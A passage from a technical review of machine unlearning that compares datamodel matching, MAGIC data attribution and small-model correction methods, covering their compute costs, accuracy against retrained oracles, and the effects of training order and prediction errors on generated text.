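| Gradient ascent | 88.07 | 10.92 | 88.48 |

DMM avoids the drops in accuracy that SCRUB and gradient ascent show on some forget sets. But its accuracy is about one to one and a half points above the oracle's, which is odd for a method that should reproduce the oracle. Unlearning probably isn't the cause, because DM-Direct has the same advantage on a forget set of ten random images, where it barely changes the original model's outputs. The original models used for DMM and DM-Direct may have been slightly better, or the evaluation may have differed. The table is good evidence that DMM does not damage the model, but it can't establish that DMM matches the oracle's accuracy to within a point.

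Estimating targets with TRAK took about a thousandth of the compute that regression datamodels needed. With TRAK targets, DMM's KLoM was worse than with regression datamodels but still clearly better than that of any earlier method at the same fine-tuning budget, which suggests that even rough targets are better than none. These results are also shown only in plots, and only for CIFAR-10.

### Later tests and criticism

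Rinberg and colleagues published the models and forget sets as a benchmark, and mention a public leaderboard only as a possible addition. Other researchers have reused the metric, KLoM, more than the method. For example, *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) computes KLoM for a variant of gradient ascent on CIFAR-100, with 10 bins and groups of 10 models instead of 100.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* reran the gradient-ascent baselines, and its results agree with the original ones. Most runs either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. The best runs combined ascent with descent on similar images from the retain set. They improved the forget score without breaking the model, but used about 25% of the compute of retraining to remove 0.2% of the data. Two of the four people behind that paper also worked on *Data-Unlearn-Bench* with Rinberg, so the check is not fully independent. The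 paper did not rerun DMM.

Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning*, point out that DMM requires a developer to train thousands of models in advance, and they propose a way to predict the targets with less computation. They test it on removing whole subclasses. For example, the forget set for a classifier that separates vehicles from animals is every airplane.

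Regression on random halves of the data might predict poorly for a request to forget a whole class, such as airplanes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 airplane images, and a random half of the data nearly always contains between 2,400 and 2,600 of them, so the regression would include no models trained without airplanes. Georgiev and colleagues' forget sets had at most 1,000 images, so DMM's success on them doesn't guarantee that it would work on much larger sets.

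On the airplane test, Dine and Furon compute their own targets in less than 5% of the time one retraining takes. Their model is a pretrained image network with fixed weights and a small trainable network on top. They fit bell-shaped distributions to the fixed network's features, separately for the forgotten and retained images of each class. They then compare the fit's predictions with and without the distributions for forgotten images to estimate the change in each logit, scale these changes, and add them to the original model's output. The table compares one version of this method with others on the airplane test, where each method could use up to 10% of the compute of retraining.

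| Model | Accuracy on airplanes | KL divergence from the oracle on airplanes (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 5.0 |
| Retrained | 59.1% | 0.010 |
| Estimated logit change | 61.9% | 0.48 |
| Retain-set descent | 95.7% | 2.7 |
| SCRUB | 4.1% | 29 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 2,400 |

The "retrained" row gives the average divergence between two independently retrained models. The estimated targets are about fifty times further from the oracle than that, but much closer than any of the older methods. Fine-tuning the network toward the targets quickly brought it slightly closer to the oracle than the targets themselves, without a stopping rule. This supports the general approach of predicting targets and then matching them, in a different setting and with a different predictor.

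### When the upfront cost pays off

The compute shown in the KLoM plots is for fine-tuning only. Georgiev and colleagues leave out the compute for the datamodels because the developer estimates them once and can then use them for any number of forget sets. They add that this omission is standard in unlearning research. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) justifies its own upfront compute in the same way, but its main upfront step is training a base model on privacy-protected data, whereas datamodels require training thousands of models.

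Whether the argument works for DMM depends on the number of requests. Let one full retraining take 1 unit of compute. Training on half the data for the same number of epochs takes 0.5 units, so training 20,000 half-data models takes 10,000 units. If DMM then uses 0.05 units per request, each request saves 0.95 units compared with retraining. The savings exceed the upfront compute after 10,000 / 0.95 requests, or about 10,527.

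| Source of targets | Upfront cost (full retrainings) | Requests before DMM is cheaper | Images deleted by then, at 10 per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 half-data models | 10,000 | 10,527 | 105,270 |
| 1,000 half-data models | 500 | 527 | 5,270 |
| TRAK | about 10 | 11 | 110 |

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. With 20,000 models, a developer who receives requests for ten images at a time would run out of data before breaking even. With 1,000 models, the same would happen with requests for 100 images at a time, because breaking even would take 527 requests, or 52,700 images. Only TRAK breaks even while most of the dataset remains. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that even the most efficient attribution methods require at least about as much compute as training the original model.

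These figures favour DMM because they leave out the regressions and the storage. They also assume that the alternative is to retrain separately for every request. A developer who can wait would collect requests and retrain once per batch, so the comparison should count updates rather than requests. At one update a day, DMM would start to save computation overall after about 17 months with 1,000 models and almost 29 years with 20,000.

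The case for using 1,000 models rests mostly on one plot of DM-Direct's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The average KLoM score stayed at roughly 0.7 to 0.8 as the number of models increased from 1,000 to 40,000, so the extra models don't seem worth training for small forget sets. The plot does not cover forget sets as large as a whole subclass.

DMM answers each request faster than full retraining, but for this small network the gain is slight. Training a model on half the data takes about 17 seconds, so full retraining takes around 34, while DMM's fine-tuning takes under two. Training the 20,000 models DMM needs upfront takes 94 hours. The gain would be larger for a model that takes weeks to train, but so would the upfront computation, and *Ascent Fails to Forget* questions whether the method can scale if all of its computation is counted.

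### Many requests in a row

Spreading the computation for one set of datamodels over hundreds of unlearning requests assumes that the datamodels stay accurate throughout. Georgiev and colleagues tested only single requests. They suggest handling several by applying DMM repeatedly, but warn that after too many updates the model may have changed so much that the developer has to "recalibrate" the datamodels.

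If datamodels and fine-tuning were both perfect, handling forget requests one at a time, subtracting each forget set's datamodel weights in turn, would give the same result as handling them together. In practice, fine-tuning leaves errors, and these carry over into the next round because its targets start from the current model's outputs. Suppose each round leaves the logit of one retained image 0.05 too low. After 100 rounds, the logit is 5 too low. If the errors were equally likely to go up or down, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.5. The retain-set error in oracle matching may not cancel. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that it comes from fine-tuning reversing the original overfitting, which would push in the same direction every time.

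A developer could keep these errors out of new targets by storing the original model's outputs and always subtracting from them the datamodel weights of all the images deleted so far. But fine-tuning could no longer include the forget images already deleted, so later updates could shift the model's outputs on them without correction.

Datamodels also go out of date, because an example's influence depends on what else is in the training set. In the earlier example of two near-duplicate images, deleting one lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 and deleting both lowers it to 0, but the datamodel gives each image a weight of 2.5. If DMM deletes them one after the other, the errors cancel and its target ends at 0. But suppose the developer retrains the model between the two requests, to remove accumulated errors, and keeps the old datamodels. The margin is then 4, and the second deletion gives a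 target of 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 instead of 0. A datamodel refitted without the first image would give the second a weight of 4, which makes the target 0.

Refitting the datamodels to describe training without the deleted images requires training most of the models again. Each model was trained on half the data, so it had a one-in-two chance of missing any given image. After ten deletions, only about 20 of the 20,000 models have trained on none of the deleted images. Each recalibration adds another 500 to 10,000 retrainings.

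Benchmarks for successive unlearning requests now exist, but DMM has not yet been tested on them. *ICU-Bench* (2026) gives models that handle both text and images a series of forgetting tasks, and finds that gradient ascent often causes a severe loss of general ability. Its efficiency comparison covers six methods, not including DMM.

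## How far the predictions can be trusted for language models

Training thousands of large language models to fit datamodels is too expensive, so unlearning targets for a large language model would have to come from a method that needs only one or a few training runs. These methods, including TRAK, have mostly been poor at predicting how a retrained language model behaves. *MAGIC*, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published in April 2025, is an exception. Its predictions were almost perfect in their tests, but those tests differ from an unlearning request in several ways.

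### Differentiating through the training run

MAGIC gives each training example i an importance wᵢ, which multiplies the example's loss during training. An importance of 1 means ordinary training, and 0 removes the example. A measured output f, such as the loss on one test question, then depends on all the importances. MAGIC computes the slope gᵢ, the rate at which f changes with wᵢ when every importance is 1, and predicts

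f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ gᵢ · (wᵢ − 1).

Removing a forget set F sets its importances to 0, so

predicted output = original output − Σ_F gᵢ.

This is DM-Direct's formula with slopes in place of datamodel weights. Statisticians call the list of slopes the influence function. TRAK estimates it from gradients at the end of training, whereas MAGIC computes it exactly by following the training run backwards:

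1. Train the model with a fixed random seed, and save its state (the weights and the optimizer's running averages) at intervals.
2. Compute how the measured output depends on each of the final weights.
3. Go back one update at a time. At each update, reload the state and the batch of examples, and compute how much each example in the batch affected the measured output through that update. Then compute how the output depends on the state before the update.
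4. For each example, add up its contributions from all the updates that used it.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and the measured output is its final value. Example A moves the weight halfway to 2, and then example B moves it halfway to 4, so the weight goes from 0 to 1 to 2.5. MAGIC calculates each example's slope by working backwards through training. B's update added 1.5, so B's slope is 1.5. It also halved the effect of A's update, which had added 1, so A's slope is 0.5. MAGIC therefore predicts 2.0 without A and 1.0 without B, and both are exactly right. Without either example, the weight would stay at 0, but MAGIC predicts 2.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5. Adding the slopes gives the wrong answer because B's update partly overwrote A's.

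### Tests on random removals

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random parts of a training set, retrained with the same seed and batch order, and compared predicted with true losses. Their score was LDS, the rank correlation over many such removals. They used three models:

- **Gemma-2B**, a Google language model with two billion weights. They fine-tuned it on about 300,000 instructions with answers, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest. The measured outputs were its losses on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97. TRAK and EK-FAC, another method that works from the final weights, did no better than chance.
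- **GPT-2**, with 125 million weights, fine-tuned for four epochs on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia. For 50 held-out passages, MAGIC's correlation was close to 1 when the removals were small.
- **ResNet-9**, trained on CIFAR-10. The correlation was 0.96 with 1% removed, against 0.25 for existing methods.

Other groups have reproduced the GPT-2 result. In their paper on *Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2 400 times and got a correlation of 0.983. In the same test, EK-FAC scored 0.257 and SOURCE, which approximates the backward pass by dividing training into a few segments, scored 0.387.

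MAGIC's accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%. Some decline is expected, because the slopes describe small changes around the full dataset. How quickly accuracy falls depends on the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), which Ilyas co-wrote, reports that the correlation on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small GPT-2-style model fine-tuned on short stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases.

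MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size. TRAK's and EK-FAC's were so far off in size that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same axes. LDS does not detect this kind of error.

### One number per backward pass

Each backward pass gives the slopes for a single measured output and takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A developer who wanted to know that output for only one forget set would do better to retrain. The pass is worthwhile only because the same slopes apply to every possible forget set.

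Oracle matching needs predictions for many outputs. The CIFAR-10 request in the previous section involved 21,000 logits, so MAGIC would need computation equal to at least 63,000 training runs, compared with 10,000 for the most compute-intensive set of datamodels. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this by measuring weighted sums of outputs, since one pass can handle any such sum. For 500 test tokens on the short-story model, 500 passes gave a correlation of 0.995, 100 passes gave 0.55, and 50 gave 0.39.

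These tests also measured loss on fixed text. A model's loss on a passage shows how well it predicts that passage, but not which words it would write instead. In *MathaMAGICal*, for example, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic and tested them on 200 problems. At an early checkpoint, the main model solved none of the problems, yet MAGIC's predictions of how removing data would change its loss on them had a correlation of about 0.99 with the actual changes. None of these changes was large enough to produce a correct answer.

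### This model or an average one

MAGIC's high correlations depend partly on reusing the seed. Normally the output f of a retrained model varies from run to run, and the error of a prediction f̂ splits into two parts:

average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average of f)² + variance of f.

Ilyas and Engstrom call the squared distance from the average the reducible error, because a better method could shrink it. The variance is irreducible, because models trained on the same data can differ in ways that no method can predict from the data alone. For example, the three oracles of Cho and colleagues assigned one answer negative log-likelihoods of 1.2, 2.8 and 6.4 nats. Their average is 3.5 and their variance is 4.7, so a method that predicted the average perfectly would still miss a typical oracle by about 2.2 nats.

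Fixing the initial weights and the batch order removes the variance but changes the question. The usual question is how a newly trained model would behave, on average, without the forget set. Ilyas and Engstrom ask how one particular model would have turned out if the same training run had omitted the forget set. Their comparison therefore puts TRAK at some disadvantage, because it averages over several models to answer the usual question.

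Either question can provide a target for unlearning, but the resulting models differ. If a developer trained many models and turned each one into its own counterfactual, the result would be a set of retrained models with their natural variation, as the definition of exact unlearning requires. (They would differ slightly from fresh runs, because an importance of 0 leaves a gap in a batch that a fresh run would fill.) If the developer instead fine-tuned every model toward the average prediction, the models would be too similar to each other and would score poorly on KLoM. Averaging counterfactuals over many seeds also answers the usual question, but the average can't be used to recover a particular model's counterfactual.

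DM-Direct is a compromise because it shifts every model's output by the same average effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, show how this can fail. In a simple regression problem, removing one training point hardly moved the average prediction but made the retrained models disagree much more. They propose predicting the whole distribution by computing a separate shift for each of many trained models. This worked on a small concrete-strength dataset and on handwritten digits, but they did not test it on language models. They also point out that LDS checks only the average.

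Counterfactuals for a particular model are also limited in practice because they apply to only one training run. Lee and colleagues compared MAGIC's scores for the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09, so a block that helped in one run was about as likely as any other to hurt in another. *f-INE* (2025) reports that two older methods, influence functions and TRAK, also give inconsistent scores when the order of the data changes. A developer would therefore need the batch order and saved states of the original run. As Quirke and colleagues note, anyone who downloads an open model usually gets only its final weights, and can apply MAGIC only to their own fine-tuning.

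### Removing related examples

A deletion request usually covers many examples about the same thing, which a random 1% of a training set rarely contains. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that the sum of documents' scores does not equal the effect of removing them as a group. They also distinguish the effect of giving an example slightly less weight from the effect of removing it. MAGIC computes the first effect exactly and uses it to estimate the second.

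One remedy is to add a term for each pair of removed examples. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) derive such a term in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* from the curvature of the measured output around the trained weights. In all six of their tests, it predicted the effect of removing groups substantially better than a plain sum did. The models were logistic regressions and small neural networks, the largest a ResNet-9, so it is unclear how much the term would help with a language model. Forgetting 10,000 examples would also involve about 50 million pairs.

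Much of the evidence about related examples in language models concerns whether attribution methods can find them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. They checked whether attribution methods gave the highest scores to the documents that taught each fact. TRAK found the document about 90% of the time when a single document taught the fact, but found fewer than 10% of the documents when 50 differently worded ones taught it. EK-FAC's rate fell from 70% to 45%.

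Even when a developer already knows which documents to remove, as with a deletion request, adding up their scores can't give the right total if those scores are no higher than those of unrelated documents. This happens partly because the gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the model's probability p for a token approaches 1. Using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), whose gradient does not shrink this way, and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Log-odds could also improve unlearning targets, as margins did for images. Counting only the top tokens is less promising for targets, because the resulting score no longer estimates the effect of removing the whole document.

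Lee and colleagues removed whole categories of arithmetic text and retrained the model from a checkpoint where it had just begun to solve the test problems. Each removal took out an eighth of the data, and they repeated the experiment with three seeds.

| Removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
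| Procedures in words | 144 |

MAGIC's scores for the worked examples averaged close to zero, because about as many of the blocks with extreme scores seemed harmful as helpful. Adding up the scores would have suggested that removing the worked examples had a small effect, but the model learned nothing without them. The comparison is inexact because the scores covered two epochs and the removals covered eight. Worked examples were also the only category written in the format of the test. Still, one would expect this result if each block is replaceable while the others remain, as with the near-duplicate images discussed earlier.

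Targeted removals show that good scores identify the right data. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight model mostly on biosecurity text and used MAGIC to score every token. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. *DATE-LM* (2025) retrained language models without the ten highest-scoring examples for each corrupted fact. These models repeated the false answer less often than models retrained without examples chosen by simpler methods. Both tests only compare one removal with another, so they don't check whether the predicted change had the right size.

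### Pretraining data

MAGIC's language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, but copyrighted books and private web pages usually enter a model during pretraining, which is far longer. Lee and colleagues tried MAGIC on a full pretraining run of 30,518 updates for a model with 86 million weights. The sensitivity that MAGIC computes backwards through the run grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per update, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. Ordinary 32-bit numbers can only represent values up to about 10³⁸, so 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Capping the growth made all the scores finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, too low to distinguish from chance with 12 retrained models each.

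The predictions worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 152 million weights for 100 more updates from each of four checkpoints, and computed scores only for the data used in those updates. The correlation was 0.86 at one checkpoint and at least 0.99 at the other three. On the smaller model, the correlation over 400 updates was −0.08, although the batch size may also have contributed to this result.

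Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, explain why length matters. Treating an update as linear introduces a small error that grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate over the remaining updates. They used their own related method, which accounts for the AdamW optimizer, to predict the effect of leaving an example out of one update. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.28 to 0.67 when they cut the learning rate to a twelfth. Matching the optimizer also mattered. A version that assumed plain gradient descent had correlations of 0.16 and 0.33 at the same two learning rates.

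MAGIC also works only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's importance should roughly double the change in the output. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures are not smooth and that finding a smooth version can take work. For the language models, they changed the Adam optimizer slightly. A simple alternative is to train for a few hundred updates first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then does not account for any of the data used in those updates. Neither option helps much with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

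Methods that need less compute can cover all of pretraining but are less reliable. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Coalson and others, who used EK-FAC to find the documents that made a 160-million-weight model produce toxic text. Training without the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Leaving out the top half reduced it by 33% and made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. Suppressing selected tokens instead of whole documents cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten, so the document scores had mixed relevant and irrelevant text. But a request to delete a document covers all of its tokens.

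### Predicting a large model from a small one

A developer might instead retrain small models without the forget set and assume that a large model would change the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models of various sizes on ten collections of text and compared their losses on six test sets. Ranking the collections by loss generally gave similar results for models with 57 million weights and models with 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less compute. The smallest models, which used 370 times less, still produced rankings similar to the large models' on four test sets, but much less similar on the other two, the question sets SQuAD and TriviaQA.

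These results are encouraging for choosing training data, but less so for unlearning. A deletion request may remove one document in a million, whereas switching training collections replaces all of a model's data. TriviaQA tests recall of facts, which many requests concern, and a large model can memorize details that a small one never learns. Even a perfect correlation would give only the direction of a change, so a developer would still have to work out its size in the large model. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution with small models only on images. On ImageNet, scores from a network a thousand times smaller than the largest one predicted the largest network's behavior almost as well as its own scores did, but the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.21.

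### The order of training

Language models usually go through several stages, such as pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training, so a retrained model's outputs depend on the order of the stages as well as on the data. Yu and colleagues show in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that this causes problems for what they call local methods, such as gradient ascent and NPO, which use only gradients on the forget set.

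Their theorem concerns linear regression with more features than examples. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and another on B and then on A. Each stage penalizes moving away from the weights of the previous one, so the two models end up slightly different. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. After enough steps t, the average squared difference between their predictions on test data is at least

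C · (1 + ρ)²ᵗ,

where C and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data and on how far apart the models were at the start. The difference therefore grows exponentially. A single retrained model can't be close to both, so at least one of them must miss it.

Suppose the two models predict 1.0 and 0.9 for a forgotten point, and each ascent step multiplies a prediction's distance from the label by 1.2. The gap between the models also grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, from 0.1 to 3.8 after 20 steps. Giving each model its own target, retrained in its own order, would not solve this problem for gradient ascent, because those two targets are a fixed distance apart and the gap between the unlearned models eventually exceeds any fixed distance.

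Yu and colleagues looked for the same effect in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last and kept the other three datasets in the same order. They then unlearned the refusals for one epoch. The table shows how far gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusing.

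| Position of refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.48 | 5.3 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.33 | 10.1 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 0.62 | 8.1 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.15 | 0.5 | −0.86 |

Unlearning used half the learning rate for the two largest models. Side effects varied just as much. After gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed between orders by 24 percentage points for Llama 13B and 28 for Qwen 14B. NPO and a simplified version of it gave similar results, and the differences appeared within the first few steps.

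Every model in the table forgot the refusals most slowly when it had just learned them. TOFU always tests forgetting on part of a model's latest fine-tuning, so a method tuned on TOFU may act much faster, and do more damage, on material from an earlier stage.

The order also affected how deeply a model forgot. In a smaller experiment on Llama 3.2-3B, Yu and colleagues taught the model two differently worded answers to each of 40 unsafe questions, along with a refusal, in six orders. They then unlearned one of the wordings. The other wording also became unlikely in only two of the six orders.

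None of this directly rules out datamodel matching. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use information about the retain set, and datamodel matching uses it both to predict the targets and to fine-tune toward them. Targets can also keep the gap between the two models in the example above from growing. If both models had the same target and each step brought them 20% closer to it, the gap of 0.1 would shrink to about 0.001 in 20 steps. With DM-Direct, each model's target starts from its own output, so the gap would stay near 0.1.

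The order of training affects what the target should be, because "the model retrained without the forget set" defines one distribution of models only once someone specifies the training stages and their order. The obvious choice is the original order, and the predictions then have to reflect it. MAGIC's predictions do so automatically because MAGIC follows the original run. To fit datamodels, a developer would have to train each of the thousands of models through all the stages in that order.

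Reinforcement learning makes the choice harder, because the model trains on answers it has written. Without certain pretraining documents, it would have written different answers and so trained on different data. A developer has to decide whether the retrained model should learn from the old answers, as MAGIC's formula assumes, or write new ones.

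## Setting targets for generated text

A CIFAR-10 image needs ten targets, one per class, but a text needs one for every token in the vocabulary at every position. A passage of 300 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 needs 300 × 50,000 = 15 million targets. The earlier request to delete 100 dog photographs needed only 21,000.

MAGIC needs three to five training runs for each predicted number, so one passage would take 45 to 75 million runs. Regression datamodels would require thousands of trained language models and 15 million regressions per passage. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that predicting every logit would take a great deal of computation for language modelling, and that their method needs additional techniques first.

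No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied datamodel matching to a language model. *MAGIC* mentions unlearning only as a possible future use of its predictions. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) considers an earlier step, finding the data behind an unlearning request in a corpus of trillions of tokens. It describes using influence functions and datamodels for this step as an open challenge.

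The matching step works for text when the targets are right. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* fine-tuned small language models to match a true oracle's token probabilities, with KL divergence as the loss, until the outputs closely agreed. No method yet predicts those probabilities for language models with a practical amount of compute.

### How prediction errors change the text

Suppose a model has memorized that an invented author's father was a florist. In this example, only three tokens can follow "Her father was a". DM-Direct subtracts the forget set's influence from each logit, which gives the target logits below. The last column shows the result if the developer underestimates the influence on "florist" at 3.0.

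| Next token | Original logit | Influence | Target logit | Original probability | Target probability | With influence 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| florist | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| teacher | 2 | −0.3 | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| doctor | 1 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

With the correct influences, the probability of "florist" falls from 0.94 to 0.11. With the underestimate, it falls only to 0.36. Someone who asks the question twice would then see "florist" at least once 59% of the time, compared with 21% for the retrained model. More fine-tuning would only keep the probability at 0.36. If the developer instead overestimated the influence at 7.0, the target probability would be 0.01, and matching it would reliably push the probability below the retrained model's 0.11.

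Errors on the other tokens can damage the text itself. At most positions in a real passage, tens of thousands of tokens would make no sense. Suppose that these tokens together have a probability of 0.1% in the retrained model, and that the errors in their predicted logits are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The errors don't cancel, because probability depends on the exponential of the logit. An error of +2 multiplies a token's probability by about 7.4, which adds more than an error of −2 removes. On average, the nonsensical tokens' total probability also grows by a factor of about 7.4, to 0.7%. The chance that a 300-token response contains at least one of them rises from 26% to 89%, and each one becomes part of the context for the tokens after it.

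Sampling only from the most likely tokens would hide much of this damage. But a target's fluency depends on the prediction used to set it, so a model that accurately matches a bad target could produce gibberish.

Targets computed along a forgotten passage also cover only the contexts in that passage. Once the model writes "teacher" instead of "florist", the passage no longer contains the sentence it is continuing. The developer has to hope that the fine-tuning generalizes to such sentences, or generate new text and predict another 50,000 logits for each token.

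### Predicting fewer numbers

Predicting logits for only the original model's most likely tokens would reduce the computation. With 20 tokens per position, the 300-token passage needs 6,000 numbers instead of 15 million, though MAGIC would still need at least 18,000 training runs. The loss of accuracy could be small. In the example above, correcting only the logit for "florist" gives it a probability of 0.14 instead of 0.11. However, the retrained model's most likely token might not be among the original model's top 20. Nobody appears to have tested this approach with targets from data attribution.

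Predicting only the loss takes even less computation, since a passage has a single total loss. MAGIC has predicted such losses accurately for small random removals, but it was tested only on prediction. For the 400 answers in TOFU's 10% forget set, it would need 1,200 to 2,000 fine-tuning runs. A loss target also doesn't specify which tokens should receive the lost probability. A model could reach the right loss on "florist" while giving the other 89% to a nonsensical token. In the closest test, Hayes and colleagues tried giving each random string its own stopping point, but this did not prevent overshooting.

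Cong and colleagues work with whole answers instead of tokens. For each candidate answer to a question, they write

log-probability after retraining = original log-probability − the forget set's contribution.

EASE estimates a contribution for each candidate answer and applies these contributions to the deployed model's probabilities. Its formula resembles DM-Direct's, except that the probabilities must then be rescaled to add up to one. A question with ten candidate answers needs ten contributions, however long the answers are, so EASE suits questions with a short list of plausible answers better than open-ended writing.

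Luong and Chen get a full set of token probabilities from a short calculation instead of many training runs. They use the pretrained base model and the retain set to move the fine-tuned model part of the way toward the oracle, then scale up the change in its predictions. In a preliminary check on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter model, they took half a step and doubled the resulting change. They estimated that the log-probability of the forgotten answers would drop by 1.9 nats per token, and the true drop was 2.45. This is a moderate underestimate on average, and the errors on individual tokens may be larger.

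### Generic predictions and pairs of small models

Other methods replace the prediction with a rule of thumb. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and assumed that any token whose logit rose was specific to them. Their target lowered those logits:

target = original logit − α · max(0, copy's logit − original logit),

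where α is a positive setting. They also replaced distinctive names in the text with generic ones, and then fine-tuned the original model toward the resulting "generic" predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method, RKLD, which finds the tokens whose logits consistently rise after fine-tuning and subtracts an amount that the developer chooses.

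These targets are specific to each token, but they depend on α rather than on the retain set. If extra training raised the logit for "florist" from 5 to 8, its target probability would be 0.42 with α = 1 and 0.14 with α = 1.5. The method provides no way to tell which is closer to the retrained model's probability.

A pair of small models can provide that missing information. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, fine-tune one small model on the forget set and another on the retain set, and use the difference between them to correct the large model:

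target = large model's log-probability − α · (forget model's log-probability − retain model's log-probability).

If the small models were the same size as the large one, with one trained on all the data and the other only on the retain set, α = 1 would recover the retrained model exactly. Smaller models can also recover it if removing the forget set changes their log-probabilities in proportion to the change in the large model. For example, if the small pair's change is two-thirds of the large model's for every token, α = 1.5 corrects for the difference. In the florist example, the pair would estimate an influence of 3.0, and multiplying by 1.5 would give the true 4.5. But if the pair's change is two-thirds of the large model's for one token and one-third for another, no single α is right for both.

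Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this on news articles from MUSE, an unlearning benchmark, using 7-billion-parameter models to correct a 13-billion-parameter one. The corrected model scored 20.5 for reproducing forgotten articles word for word, compared with 21.0 for the retrained model. On questions about those articles, it scored 36.4, compared with 38.1. Gradient ascent scored zero on both measures and on questions about retained articles.

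An older method with the same structure shows that the small models' training matters. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) starts with two identical small models, adds the difference in their logits to the large model's logits, and trains one of the small models with an ordinary unlearning objective applied to the sum. If that objective is gradient ascent, the summed logits still have no target. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) argued that, for this reason, the method cannot avoid degenerate text or the loss of other knowledge.

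In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) compared these approaches on TOFU. They corrected the probabilities of an 8-billion-weight Llama model using two 1-billion-weight ones, the first fine-tuned on all the data and the second on the retain set. Then they fine-tuned the large model on the forget set to match the corrected probabilities, so that it no longer needed the small models. Their method has the same two steps as datamodel matching, but uses a pair of small models in place of the datamodels. Higher scores are better in the table, and the overall score combines the other three.

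| Model or method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Small pair, α = 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Small pair, then matching | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Small pair, 20 tokens suppressed | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
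| Eldan and Russinovich's method | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Offset unlearning | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The small pair came very close to the retrained model on all three measures, and matching kept most of that closeness. Suppressing the 20 tokens on which the models disagreed most scored 0.85 overall, above the retrained model's 0.78, because the forgetting score keeps rising after a model has forgotten more than the retrained model would. The higher score is therefore a worse result if the goal is to reproduce the retrained model.

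By comparing their results with a retrained model, Merchant and Levy found that the best α was 1.5 with 1-billion-weight models and 1.2 with 3-billion-weight ones, which suggests that smaller models show less of the forget set's effect. A developer without a retrained model would naturally choose α = 1, which gave a privacy score of only 0.53 with the 1-billion-weight pair.

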